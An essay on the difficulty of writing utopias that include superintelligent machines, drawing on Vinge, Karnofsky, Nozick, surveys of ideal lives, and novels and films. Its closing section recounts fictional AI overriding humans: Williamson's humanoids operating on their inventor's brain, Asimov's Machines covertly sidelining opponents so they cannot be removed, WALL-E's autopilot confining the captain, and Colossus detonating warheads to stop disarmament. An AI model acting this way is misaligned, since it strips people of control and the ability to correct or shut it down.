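Vinge suggested that science fiction writers had felt this first, because their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do. They could once place the unimaginable millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" not far ahead. Even an empire covering a few planets seemed to belong to whatever came after humans. Vinge expected the trouble to spread to other arts, and said he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects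 once ordinary technology could do anything visible. Locus calls the essay hugely influential among science fiction writers.

In the best outcome Vinge can think of, people would be practically immortal and would grow into their own successors. Anyone who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". He still finds this future deeply strange, because its minds could copy themselves, merge and split, and he doubts that ideas of good and evil made for separate, stable minds would fit it. If he is right, a utopia about the enhanced people may be impossible to write, because readers must be able to recognise it as good. But Vinge gives only one sentence to the people who stay human, whose lives most readers would want to hear about.

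In *Vernor Vinge*, a later interview in Lightspeed, Vinge explained the wall by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. Somebody could bring Twain to the twenty-first century and explain it to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. The comparison is probably too strong, because a goldfish can't ask questions, whereas people living beside a superintelligent machine could question it all day, and it ought to be very good at explaining. It couldn't get everything across, but they could surely learn enough to talk about their own lives.

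Some writers have tried to depict a world with superintelligent machines despite the difficulty of imagining one. Vinge thought the most courageous attempt was Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), which follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s. He added that, by Stross's own account, the last part was no longer a serious claim about what such a world would be like.

The difficulty of imagining what a cleverer machine would do is a bigger obstacle to writing utopias than disasters. If a machine wants everybody dead, the author doesn't need to know its plan, because everybody dies whichever plan it uses. If it wants everybody to live well, there are countless ways to arrange this, and the machine would presumably think of better ones than the author has. Writers of disasters do have trouble when the humans are supposed to win, and they usually respond by making the machine less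 intelligent.

### Where writers put the machine

Vinge told Strange Horizons that a reader of hard science fiction can often spot the device an author has used to keep the world intelligible, so that the author can still tell a story about "human-size characters". He mentioned a great disaster that sets technology back to a level people can describe. Other authors have found less drastic solutions.

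In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), humans rose up against thinking machines thousands of years before the story begins, and their religion still forbids anyone to build one. Herbert calls the revolt the Butlerian Jihad, which many readers take as a nod to Samuel Butler, whose Erewhonians fought a similar war. Because of the ban, people with extraordinary abilities have to do the work machines once did. Mentats are trained to serve as living computers, and navigators take a drug that lets them guide ships between the stars. The characters also live under emperors and barons, and the novel doesn't show what life with friendly machines would have been like.

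In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge invented physics that limits where superintelligence can exist. The galaxy is divided into zones, and the limit on how well anything can think gets lower towards the centre. Godlike minds can exist only at the outer edge, and faster-than-light starships work in a belt inside that. Vinge told *Lightspeed* magazine that this was a "magical assumption" to get round the limits that the singularity puts on writers. His human characters keep their ships, trades and families because they live where no superintelligence can run. When one of the godlike minds wants to act among them, it does so through a man it has put together from human remains. Anyone who hoped to live well under a kind superintelligence would have to move to the outer edge, and the novel doesn't show that life.

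In Spike Jonze's *Her*, the machine stays until it has outgrown the people. For most of the film, Samantha, the operating system that Theodore loves, is about as clever as a quick, funny woman. Then she starts talking to other operating systems without words while Theodore waits, and she admits that she has many other relationships. According to Mapping Contemporary Cinema's summary of the ending, all the operating systems leave their owners to explore higher forms of consciousness, and Theodore and his friend Amy look out over the city from a roof. The departure lets the humans turn back to each other, and it comes just when Jonze would have had to show a man living with something far cleverer than he is. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels include a similar exit, which he calls Sublimation, but most of his Minds choose to stay.

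The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem did write in the voice of such a machine. *Golem XIV* (1981) is a set of lectures by a supercomputer that was built for military strategy but took up philosophy instead, with a foreword and afterword by imaginary scientists. The book's instructions for first-time visitors, printed in Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, warn that Golem has no personality or character in any sense a human would intuitively understand, though it may behave as if it had both.

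Lem wrote the lectures by giving Golem his own ideas. He said that many of its opinions about the accidental origin of human beings were his, only "with more emphasis and pathos", though he didn't share its view that human emotions were redundant. In a letter on Lem.pl's *Votum separatum*, he describes the freedom of putting his most brazen thoughts into the "iron mouth" of a computer. Golem is therefore about as clever as Lem, and seems cleverer because of its tone and its complaint that what it has to report gets lost when put into human language. The humans in the book are there to listen, and readers learn little about how they live. Attendance at the lectures falls, and Golem eventually stops communicating, for reasons nobody discovers.

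A very short story by Chiang (2000) leaves out the greater minds and shows how humans try to understand their work. It first appeared in *Nature* as "Catching crumbs from the table", and according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, he renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection. The greater minds are "metahumans" rather than machines, but they pose the same problem for the author. Their parents chose a gene therapy for them when they were embryos. The story takes the form of an editorial in a science journal that hasn't received original research for twenty-five years, because metahumans now do all of it and share their findings brain to brain.

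Some human scientists have given up, and the rest have become interpreters. They decipher translated papers, reverse-engineer metahuman devices, and study a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance. The economy is abundant and humans are in no danger. But the parents of a metahuman child must either watch it grow incomprehensible to them or cut it off from its own kind, and hardly anyone chooses the therapy now. Critics within the story compare human science to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel is already on sale. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, accordingly give Chiang's work a postcolonial reading. The editor's cheerful tone is convincing and rather sad, and Chiang achieves all this without depicting any metahuman thought.

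In Ursula K. Le Guin's *Always Coming Home* (1985), the machines have a civilisation of their own. The Kesh, a farming and craft people in a far-future California, share the planet with the City of Mind, a self-running network of computers that directs its own evolution. According to SciFi Mind's *Ursula K. Le Guin’s Always Coming Home*, the City of Mind holds comprehensive information on every human culture, science and technology, and anyone can reach it through exchanges around the world. The Kesh consult it sparingly and give it information about their lives in return.

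The City of Mind gives information to those who ask and takes no sides. It gives the ruler of the warlike Condor people plans for tanks and planes when he wants them, although the machines he builds mostly crash. Le Guin never has to write wise advice for it, because it doesn't give any. Its restraint also leaves the Kesh to decide for themselves how to live. The Strange Horizons review says the novel differs from other utopias partly because it has no "kindly AI god" to keep order. Many readers would be glad to live with the Kesh, for reasons that have very little to do with the computers.

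Herbert and Vinge keep superhuman minds away from people, while Jonze and Lem have them leave. The robots in Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* have also left. Chiang and Le Guin let humans and greater minds keep sharing a world, but the two hardly talk. A utopia with superintelligent machines would seem to need conversations between them and humans. Banks, whose Minds mostly stay, writes these conversations by giving the Minds the manners of witty, opinionated people.

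### Advice about a marriage

Suppose Ruth, who has been married to Daniel for eleven years, asks a superintelligent machine whether she should leave him. She has known the machine since childhood and thinks of it as a friend.

An author of ordinary intelligence can write most of this scene. Ruth can raise the subject while pretending to ask about something else, leave out what happened last summer, and hope the machine will simply give her permission to go. The author can show why she went to the machine rather than to her sister. The machine's manner isn't very hard to write either, since patience and kindness look much the same at any level of intelligence. Afterwards Ruth can drive home and tell Daniel something she has never told him, and five years later be glad she did.

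The hard part to write is advice that is supposed to be better than any human could give. If the machine tells Ruth to listen more, it will sound like a marriage counsellor. If it tells her to repaint the kitchen and learn Portuguese, readers have only the author's word that this is wisdom and not one of RandomBlue's moves. The author can end the scene just as the machine begins to speak. That works once or twice, but readers will notice if it happens every time.

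The author has the advantage of knowing more about Daniel than anyone in the story does. Perhaps he lost his job in March and has been hiding it. The author can scatter clues through earlier chapters, such as a briefcase that never gets heavier, and let the machine put them together. This is Yudkowsky's trick of planting the solution early, and it has worked well in detective fiction. But it gives the machine superhuman information without superhuman judgement, since a neighbour who had seen Daniel in the park on a Tuesday could have told Ruth the same thing.

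It's also possible that the best advice about marriages is fairly ordinary, and that a superintelligent friend would differ mainly in knowing which ordinary thing to say to Ruth, and when. The author could then write the exact words, but readers couldn't see what was clever about them.

Few readers can check whether a fictional starship engine would work, but most adults have strong views about marriage. An author's limits in writing a cleverer machine are therefore most visible in the domestic scenes that would show whether people live well.

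*Her* avoids the problem by having the machine ask the question. Interview magazine's *Spike Jonze* describes Theodore's wish to know why his marriage fell apart, which a mind like Samantha's might be able to tell him. Instead, she asks him what being married is like, and he tries to explain. The scene is one of the best in the film, and Jonze could write it without knowing anything about marriage that a human couldn't know.

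### Chess champions and the human side

Novelists already write characters who are much better at something than they are themselves. Walter Tevis was a keen amateur chess player, but in *The Queen's Gambit* (1983) he made Beth Harmon one of the best players in the world. Readers who barely know the rules believe in her because Tevis shows her strength almost entirely through its effects on her and on other people. She plays whole games in her head, and the confident men she faces go quiet and then resign.

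Chess does help an author in ways that Ruth's marriage doesn't. A novelist can copy moves from real games, and today could take superhuman ones from a free program. But most readers can't tell good moves from bad ones, so the moves themselves can't convince them. More importantly, everyone agrees on what winning at chess means. Nobody argues that Beth would have been better off losing a game, whereas plenty of readers may think Ruth should have left Daniel.

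An author doesn't need superhuman intelligence to write the human side of the relationship. Augustine addresses his *Confessions* to a mind he believes is infinitely greater than his own. He doesn't try to work out God's reasoning, and the book is absorbing because it shows what it is like to be Augustine. A novelist could have Ruth wonder whether the machine had seen this coming for years, find out that Daniel had been asking it for advice too, or ignore what it told her and never learn whether that was a mistake. Her sister might be hurt that Ruth hadn't come to her. The film *Her* has some scenes like these, including a double date on which a human couple treat Samantha as a friend, and a lunch at which Theodore's ex-wife is furious to learn that he is dating software.

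Campbell's letter therefore rules out only a book told from inside a superintelligent mind, and probably any scene that depends on readers admiring the detail of such a mind's reasoning. An author could still write a book about Ruth. If authors seldom do, the limits of their own intelligence are only a small part of the reason.

An author can leave out how superintelligent machines think but still has to decide what they have achieved. The rules of chess define checkmate, but no rules define living well, so the author of a utopia has to say what people eat, who brings up the children and what happens to a man who won't cooperate. Describing these things doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and readers can object to any of them.

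## Why detailed descriptions of a good society put readers off

In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), visitors tour an experimental community in rural America. Its members work about four hours a day, choose their own jobs, and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, chess and tennis. Most people would welcome the short hours, but the community also raises its children collectively and disapproves of saying thank you, and the place seems more sinister with each new custom.

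In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky describes having this reaction to Wikipedia's summary of the novel. He agreed that each sentence about the short working day described an improvement for most people, but he still pictured fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it was all for. By the end he was imagining a place where everyone is scared to complain and nobody knows who does the enforcing.

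He argues that descriptions of utopia put readers off because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, which people need for jokes and friendships as well as for plots. They sound homogeneous because a specific description has to pick a way of life, and any one way of life appeals to only a small fraction of people. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so an invented world always seems to be missing something.

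Some of the homogeneity comes from summarising. If a novelist shows one family eating in a communal dining hall, readers will take it as that family's habit, but "Members eat together" sounds like a rule. Almost any society sounds odd when described this way. A summary of ordinary life in Ohio might say that adults hand their small children to strangers each morning and travel to large buildings, where they obey people they did not choose. Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have struck most people a thousand years ago as a horrible dystopia, though our world is probably much better than theirs.

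Karnofsky also looked for people who discuss utopias seriously at the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, but much of the talk there was about dystopia. When he asked people why they had come, a common answer was that the conference was nearby. One person there associated utopia with totalitarianism, understandably, since several twentieth-century governments killed enormous numbers of people in pursuit of a promised perfect society. But Karnofsky doubts that this history fully explains the scorn for utopias. Many people have strong views about how everyone should live today, and they aren't generally mocked just for having them.

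### Huxley's comfortable dystopia

Karnofsky's other main example is *Brave New World*. In Huxley's World State, technicians grow babies in bottles and sort them into castes from Alpha down to Epsilon. Children learn slogans from recordings played while they sleep, and adults take a drug called soma whenever they feel low. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this system on a reservation in New Mexico, where he read Shakespeare. Near the end of the book, he tells Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, that he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom. Mond answers that John is claiming the right to be unhappy and adds cancer, hunger and typhoid to the list, and John says he claims them all.

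Karnofsky thinks turning a utopia into a dystopia, as Huxley does in *Brave New World*, may be easier than it looks. Readers already worry that any future described in detail is dull, homogeneous and alien, so Huxley only has to exaggerate what they feel. This seems true of the scene in which Mond treats poetry and typhoid as inseparable. The Savage accepts this, but readers don't have to, because a society could vaccinate everybody and keep Shakespeare.

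But Karnofsky's account leaves out the worst thing in *Brave New World*, which is that technicians starve Epsilon embryos of oxygen so that they will grow up stupid enough to be content with menial work. That would be monstrous even in a lively, varied society that felt familiar to readers. The novel is a dystopia mainly because of what the state does to people, and objections to the comfort of its society are a separate matter.

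Huxley also has Mond describe two experiments. The government put all of Ireland on a four-hour working day, which led to unrest and a rise in soma consumption. On Cyprus it let 22,000 Alphas run their own society, and within six years they were fighting a civil war that killed 19,000 of them. Skinner's characters have the same four-hour day and flourish. Neither novel is evidence of how people would really spend their free time, because each author chose the result.

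In a 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley regretted that the Savage could choose only between the World State and the reservation, and said that if he rewrote the book he would add a sane community of exiles. He described a good society at length in his last novel, *Island* (1962), which is far less famous.

### Freedom with nothing to picture

An author can avoid many objections by leaving out the details. Karnofsky surveyed several hundred people about a range of utopias, some from existing books and some he wrote himself. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. In the highest-rated utopia, which focused entirely on freedom, people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, and technology has made everything affordable. A utopia centred on government scored very badly, which surprised Karnofsky because his respondents overwhelmingly identified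 with the political left.

The winning description also says that everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships, which skips the hard part of how a society would bring this about. A version that left out the happiness and wealth still came third, so freedom seems to have some appeal of its own. But people were rating short paragraphs, so a low score could mean that they disliked the society or just Karnofsky's description of it.

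Single features did much better than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial and gender discrimination all scored 4.5 or higher. Students in Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?* give similar answers. Danielle, for example, wants a world where no girl has to walk alone in fear and no child goes to bed hungry. People agree much more easily about what to get rid of than about what everyone should do afterwards.

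Readers can't picture a utopia of pure freedom. They learn that people choose their daily activities, but not what anyone does on an ordinary day. Karnofsky thinks the alternative is a specific picture that feels dull, homogeneous and alien.

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to get around this problem by offering several utopias and letting readers find a point between them. The first is a world exactly like this one except that cancer doesn't exist, which is hard to object to but not very exciting. At the other extreme, everyone is in a state of maximum pleasure all the time, which many people find repellent. In between is a world where nobody has to work to live and people make art on a scale that is impossible today. One artwork in this world takes its audience through about fifty years of a simulated life, in which they fall in love at 25, stay married through good and bad times,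 and divorce at around 50. The simulation ends after they wander into a bar and hear someone playing a song that fits the moment perfectly, and critics review the whole experience as a song.

Many people in this world want to be famous artists, and some of them fail. They still argue about taste and get jealous. Karnofsky also describes a version in which meditation has made nearly everyone much calmer, and he thinks it sounds a little more dull, homogeneous and alien. Finally, he imagines a waiting room with a door to each of the four worlds. People pick a door and decide in advance how they will reconsider that choice, and anyone can design a new world and add it. He finds this somewhat satisfying, which he wouldn't say of any of the four worlds alone.

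The fifty-year song is one of the strangest details in any of these worlds, and probably the most appealing. Perhaps readers don't mind strangeness when only some people choose it. In a later post, Karnofsky suggested that stories about sport or the performing arts can convey what a moderate utopia would feel like. The software designer Andy Matuschak (2021) singled out this idea for praise. A film about a ballet company has rivalry, injuries and heartbreak, but the dancers who don't get the part usually still have enough to eat.

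### Omelas and the price of happiness

Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" is bolder in leaving details to the reader. Its narrator describes a summer festival in a city with no king, soldiers or slaves, then worries that it sounds like a fairy tale and asks readers to fill in the details themselves. They can include trains and washing machines or leave them out, and can add an orgy if the city seems too prim. Each reader can therefore imagine an Omelas to their own taste, which ought to address most of Karnofsky's complaints.

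The narrator still expects disbelief, so she reveals the suffering child in the basement and then asks whether the people of Omelas are now more credible. Many readers will admit that they are, even though Le Guin never explains how one child's suffering could bring good harvests. The child makes the city less plausible as social engineering but more familiar, because most people who buy cheap clothes know something about comfort that depends on someone else's misery.

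Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" is an unfair test of whether readers can believe in happiness that doesn't depend on suffering. Le Guin answers for the reader, and she doesn't give the happy city any characters to care about before she introduces the child. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) says that Omelas without the child doesn't sound so bad to him. Hugo voters gave Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* an award, accepting its setting, Panga, without a suffering child.

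Still, writers seem to find it hard to leave victims out of a happy city. N. K. Jemisin wrote "The Ones Who Stay and Fight" (2018) as a reply to Le Guin and a defense of the happy city. Its narrator describes a city where everyone truly matters and gets impatient with readers who can't accept it. But the city stays that way partly because its officials kill people who have picked up, from our world, the idea that some lives are worth less than others.

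### How much happiness people ask for

Le Guin's narrator may be right that people distrust unmixed happiness. *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reports two surveys that asked what people would choose if they could have as much of a good thing as they liked. The first covered 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and the second 5,650 people in 27. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 100 meant only happiness and no sadness ever. Participants also gave an ideal IQ and an ideal lifespan, which could be "Forever".

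Most of the averages on the 100-point scales fell between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted perfect happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, well below the 160 that the questionnaire labelled "exceptionally gifted". The median ideal lifespan was 90 years for people who expected to age normally. When the researchers offered an imaginary pill for eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, and just 29% chose to live for ever.

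Hornsey and colleagues had predicted that people would ask for less in places shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, because these traditions tend to treat good and bad as parts of the same whole. They did, though the gap was modest. In the first survey, the average ideal for oneself was about 74 in those places and 80 elsewhere. Ideal lifespans differed more, with a median in both surveys of 100 years in those places and 150 elsewhere for people offered the pill. Figures for single countries varied much more between surveys. Peruvians with the pill wanted a median of 150 years in the first survey and 500 in the second.

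Hornsey says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* that people wanted good things, but not to the exclusion of darker experiences. If so, many people would agree with the Savage, and a novelist who abolishes sadness is describing a life that most readers would turn down.

But people may also have reached these numbers by taking their present lives and adjusting them upwards a bit. Ninety is slightly more than the life expectancy in most of these countries, and people in rich countries already tend to rate their lives at around seven out of ten. If people work out their ideals this way, anything drastically better will sound excessive, whether or not they would enjoy it. The pill question also promised youth to the participant and didn't mention anyone else, so a person who turned down five hundred years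 may have been thinking about outliving their children. Somebody who asks for 90 years at the age of 40 could also easily change their mind as they approach 90.

### A future that ought to shock

In "Eutopia is Scary" (2009), Yudkowsky argues that authors shouldn't aim for a future that readers are comfortable with. He uses "eutopia" to mean a future that really is good. He argues that a visitor from the past would like some things about the present and be horrified by others, including some that are improvements. An English farmer from 1650 would be delighted by anaesthetics and supermarkets, but he might be appalled to find that his doctor was an atheist, the judge was a woman and the two men next door were married. If people keep making moral progress, a better future should appal present-day readers in places too.

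Yudkowsky turned this into an exercise for writers in "Building Weirdtopia", published the same month. He points out that utopias and dystopias both tend to confirm what the reader already believed. A libertarian can read about a free-market paradise or a hell of regulations and feel vindicated by either. So he asks writers to invent a third kind of world, a weirdtopia, which sounds wrong at first but proves better than the utopia. For education, the utopia might be a brilliant tutor for every child, and the dystopia might be endless exams. In a weirdtopia, adults might keep the laws of physics secret so that every child could have the thrill of discovering them.

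Bad futures are shocking too. The farmer might be as upset by an industrial pig farm as by the woman judge, and he would have a point about the pigs. In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), future humans are in most ways kinder than people today, but they have legalised rape, and many readers took this as a reason to reject the society or the story. An author who shocks readers then has to persuade them to accept the society, usually within a few hundred pages. People in real life have much longer to adjust. Karnofsky suggests that many features of the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but that a person who lived through all 300 years of gradual change might feel fine about it.

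Carlsmith divides visions of utopia into concrete and sublime ones. Concrete utopias describe specific, human-sized things, and he worries that they are far too small. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which apes deciding whether to evolve into humans count plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes have missed nearly everything that matters about being human.

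Sublime utopias, which stress how far the future lies beyond present understanding, tend to have little concrete content. A heaven of angels singing hymns won't appeal to people who dislike hymns. A heaven of eternal union with God avoids that objection but is hard to look forward to. Carlsmith's solution is to start from the best moments people have had and imagine going much further in the same direction. He thinks Bostrom does this best in "Letter from Utopia" (2008), in which a happy being from the future writes to a present-day human. This works for a few pages, but a novel written the same way would have nobody for the reader to follow.

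Carlsmith also thinks that people's failure to imagine a perfect society is very little evidence about how good a society could be. This seems right for beings with vastly enlarged minds, but less convincing for people who stay roughly as they are. Their lives would still consist largely of meals, friends, children, and work or the lack of it, and readers know a good deal about those.

### Many societies at once

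If no single society would suit everyone, an author could describe a world containing many societies. Robert Nozick gave the best-known philosophical version of this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists a few dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

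Nozick then sets up a thought experiment:

1. You can imagine any world you like, with any inhabitants, and it will exist with you in it.
2. Everyone you imagine has the same power, so anybody who would prefer a different world can imagine it and move there.
3. The people in those new worlds can do the same, and so on.
4. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another they would rather live in that would also survive everyone having this power.

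If people are free to leave, a world in which you are king and everyone else is your servant isn't stable, because the servants would go. Brilliant people who get nothing from your company would leave too. Nozick calls a world that people aren't free to leave an "east-berlin".

Real people can't create societies by imagining them, so Nozick's practical version is a framework in which people set up communities, join any that will accept them, and leave if they are unhappy. The communities can be strict, for example by banning private property or requiring prayers at dawn, although the state that protects them does little more than enforce rights and contracts. Karnofsky's waiting room is a similar idea, and he says the winning utopia in his survey was reminiscent of Nozick's.

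The freedom to leave is worth less if leaving is difficult. A wowho joined a commune at 20, gave it her savings and has four children there at 45 can't leave as easily as someone in Nozick's thought experiment. Nozick recognised that children are a harder problem. They need to know that other communities exist, but parents in a strict community may not want their teenagers to hear about a sexually free one, so somebody has to overrule either the parents or the children.

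Somebody also has to stop one community from invading another and make sure people can leave if they want to. Nozick gives this job to a central authority, but he says little about how to keep that authority under control. Novelists who build such worlds can't skip the question so easily, because most of their plots come from it.

Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota*, a series of four novels published between 2016 and 2021, is set in the twenty-fifth century. Flying cars can cross the planet in a couple of hours, so people no longer need to live near their fellow citizens. Adults choose among seven Hives, each with its own laws and ideals, or stay outside them under one of three simpler legal codes. A Humanist, whose Hive admires great achievements, can share a house with a Cousin, whose Hive is devoted to caring for others. Most people work about twenty hours a week, and the world has been at peace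 for about three centuries. It is an appealing place, and fans enjoy discussing which Hive they would join.

Then readers learn that a small secret group has been protecting this peace by murder. When its calculations suggest that killing certain people will head off a crisis, it kills them and makes the deaths look like accidents or suicides. Palmer takes the defence of the killings seriously, since a world war could kill vastly more people. But the arrangement is uncomfortably close to Omelas, except that hardly anyone in the Hives knows about the victims. The peace collapses once the secret is out.

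In Karl Schroeder's *Lady of Mazes* (2005), the heroine, Livia Kodaly, lives on an enormous ring-shaped space habitat whose people belong to different "manifolds", each with its own customs and tools. A layer of virtual reality hides the manifolds from one another, so two people can stand in the same field and be in different societies. People who want to live by canoe and campfire don't have to see their neighbours flying overhead. Systems called tech locks switch off any technology that doesn't fit a manifold's way of life, on the theory that people who adopt a tool also adopt the values that come with it.

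The barriers between Schroeder's manifolds address a problem that Nozick's framework leaves open. One community can ruin another just by being visible and richer, as cities have emptied many villages. But Schroeder's solution depends on controlling what people can see and build. When invaders break down the barriers, the inhabitants can't restore them, and Livia has to look for help in the wider solar system, where godlike beings called anecliptics keep order.

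A superintelligent machine would be an obvious candidate for Nozick's central authority because it could watch every border and nobody could bribe it. But any machine strong enough to stop the communities from attacking each other could also take them over, and many readers would find that more frightening than an occasional war.

### Disagreement about the good

Even a perfect peacekeeper wouldn't satisfy everyone, because people care about how others live. Nozick says "imperialistic" utopians want to force everyone into one pattern, "missionary" utopians want to persuade everyone, and "existential" utopians only want their pattern to exist somewhere. His framework accommodates the missionaries and people who just want a community of their own, but not anyone who would use force.

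That rules out tyrants, but it also disappoints many other people. Someone who believes that killing animals for food is murder won't be content with a vegan village next door to a slaughterhouse. Karnofsky gives the example of economic inequality, which some people think it is important to get rid of and others to preserve. He says a world where everyone picks their own door might or might not work for everybody.

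People's own utopias differ along similar lines. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) studied what ordinary people in Australia, China, Britain and the United States want from an ideal society. Most of the answers fell into four groups, which the researchers called Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. Each vision had supporters in more than one country, though its popularity varied, and the researchers hope this could give people common ground across cultures. It also means that neighbours may want very different things. A beautifully written novel about a machine-managed society might delight the futurists, but it would be unlikely to win over someone whose ideal is a simple life with little technology.

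In *Utopia links*, the sequel to *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky recommends "Chaser 6", a short story by Alicorn about people who live as something like software. He enjoyed it, and expects it to sound like a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others. If he is right, those readers disagree about the life the story describes, not about the writing. Some readers' dislike of that life doesn't mean it lacks something everyone needs, since others would be happy to live it.

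## Why the machine's care becomes the threat

People who disagree about how to live could still share the worry that a machine managing their society might look after them in a way they came to hate, and that they would be unable to stop it.

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. Whether the hope or the fear results depends on whether people control the machine. The categories describe stories from the English-speaking West. Cave and Dihal wanted to identify the main hopes and fears rather than count them, so their survey can't show how common each one is.

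Immortality is the hope that AI will cure disease and let people live far longer. The matching fear is inhumanity, in which someone who keeps replacing body parts to stay alive ends up more machine than person. Ease is the hope of never doing drudgery again, and the matching fear is obsolescence, in which nobody needs you. Gratification is the hope that machines will fill people's free time with whatever they enjoy, including company. The matching fear is alienation, in which people prefer the machines' company and give up on one another, as Theodore is in danger of doing in *Her*. Dominance is the hope that AI weapons will protect this life from enemies, and the matching fear is an uprising, in which the weapons attack their owners.

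In a lecture on these extremes, Dihal argues that the hopes create the danger. To fulfil them, a machine needs humanlike qualities, and those same qualities would allow it to refuse. A dishwasher can neither notice that someone is lonely nor refuse to wash up.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the pairs in an online survey of 1,078 people in Britain. Those who had heard of AI rated eight short scenarios from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). They saw the scenarios in random order, without being told which were hopes. In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as excited and scores of 1 to 3 as concerned.

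| Hope and fear | Excited by the hope | Concerned by the hope | Excited by the fear | Concerned by the fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality and inhumanity | 25% | 21% | 8% | 38% |
| Ease and obsolescence | 29% | 13% | 8% | 51% |
| Gratification and alienation | 11% | 30% | 8% | 51% |
| Dominance and uprising | 17% | 34% | 7% | 45% |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. One was dominance, which isn't surprising, since smarter weapons would make many people nervous whoever owned them. The other was gratification, and its scenario was a perfect friend who listens whenever you need it and meets your every desire. Nearly three times as many people found this concerning as exciting. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw past the cheerful wording to what might follow. They also admit that their descriptions of obsolescence and alienation overlapped, which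 may have blurred the results for those two.

### When care removes every effort

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small underground rooms, with buttons for food, music, hot baths and conversation. Vashti, who lectures on music from her chair, is content. Her son Kuno wants to meet her in person and to walk on the surface. He has to train in secret, because their society has no use for muscles and kills babies who look likely to be strong, on the grounds that they wouldn't be happy. He gets out through an old shaft, and the Machine's repair equipment drags him back.

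Later the Machine begins to break down. The music develops gasping noises and the bath water smells, and people complain for a while and then get used to it. By this time they worship the Machine, and nobody understands the whole of it. When it stops, they die. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* classes the Machine as an AI system, though Forster never shows it thinking. Its benefit turned into harm long before the breakdown, when the society started fitting people to the rooms.

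The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) never break down. Underhill sells household robots in a small American town until a rival firm arrives with much better ones. The new humanoids must serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they work without charge for any customer who signs over all his property. They cook beautifully and keep the house spotless. Then they shut Underhill's wife out of the kitchen, because it contains knives, and won't let him drive. His daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play better than she ever will.

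Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, is the humanoids' inventor. He tries to destroy the distant machine that controls them and fails, so the humanoids operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and convinced that he never invented anything. To avoid the same operation, Underhill tells a humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

The humanoids become a threat when their orders to obey people and to protect them conflict, and they put protection first. If they had put obedience first, Underhill would have kept his car and his wife would have kept her kitchen. Their daughter might still have given up the violin, because no humanoid told her to stop playing.

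In *WALL-E*, after about seven centuries in space, the passengers ride in floating chairs and can barely stand, but they seem to enjoy life on board. When a living plant shows that Earth is habitable again, the captain wants to go home. The autopilot has an old order from the company that owns the ship never to return, so it confines him to his quarters. He struggles to his feet and switches it to manual. The filmmakers get rid of the machine that wouldn't obey the captain, but they don't reject helpful machines, and humans and robots rebuild Earth together over the closing credits.

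### Rulers nobody can remove

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four enormous computers called the Machines run the world economy and have ended war and hunger. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, has noticed small errors that the Machines shouldn't make, such as a steelworks producing too much steel and a canal falling behind schedule. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, have been disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

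Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells Byerley that the Machines expect disobedience and correct for it. Their errors are deliberate, and each one reduces the influence that a member of the Society might have used against the Machines. The Machines cannot harm humanity or let it come to harm, and they have concluded that losing them would harm humanity. They don't explain this because it would hurt people's pride. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it's wonderful, since there will be no more wars.

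It's hard to say where the benefit turns into harm here. A few executives get worse jobs, and everybody else is better off. But people also lose any chance of getting rid of the Machines, and most don't know they have lost it.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a supercomputer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can interfere with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, and the two demand a permanent link. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles, and one hits a Soviet oil complex. American scientists then try to disarm the missiles in secret, so Colossus sets off two warheads in their silos. It announces that it will abolish war, famine and disease and that people will come to love it, but its designer, Forbin, says they never will.

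The Americans made their mistake when they built Colossus. They wanted to keep the enemy from switching it off, but their design meant that they couldn't switch it off either.

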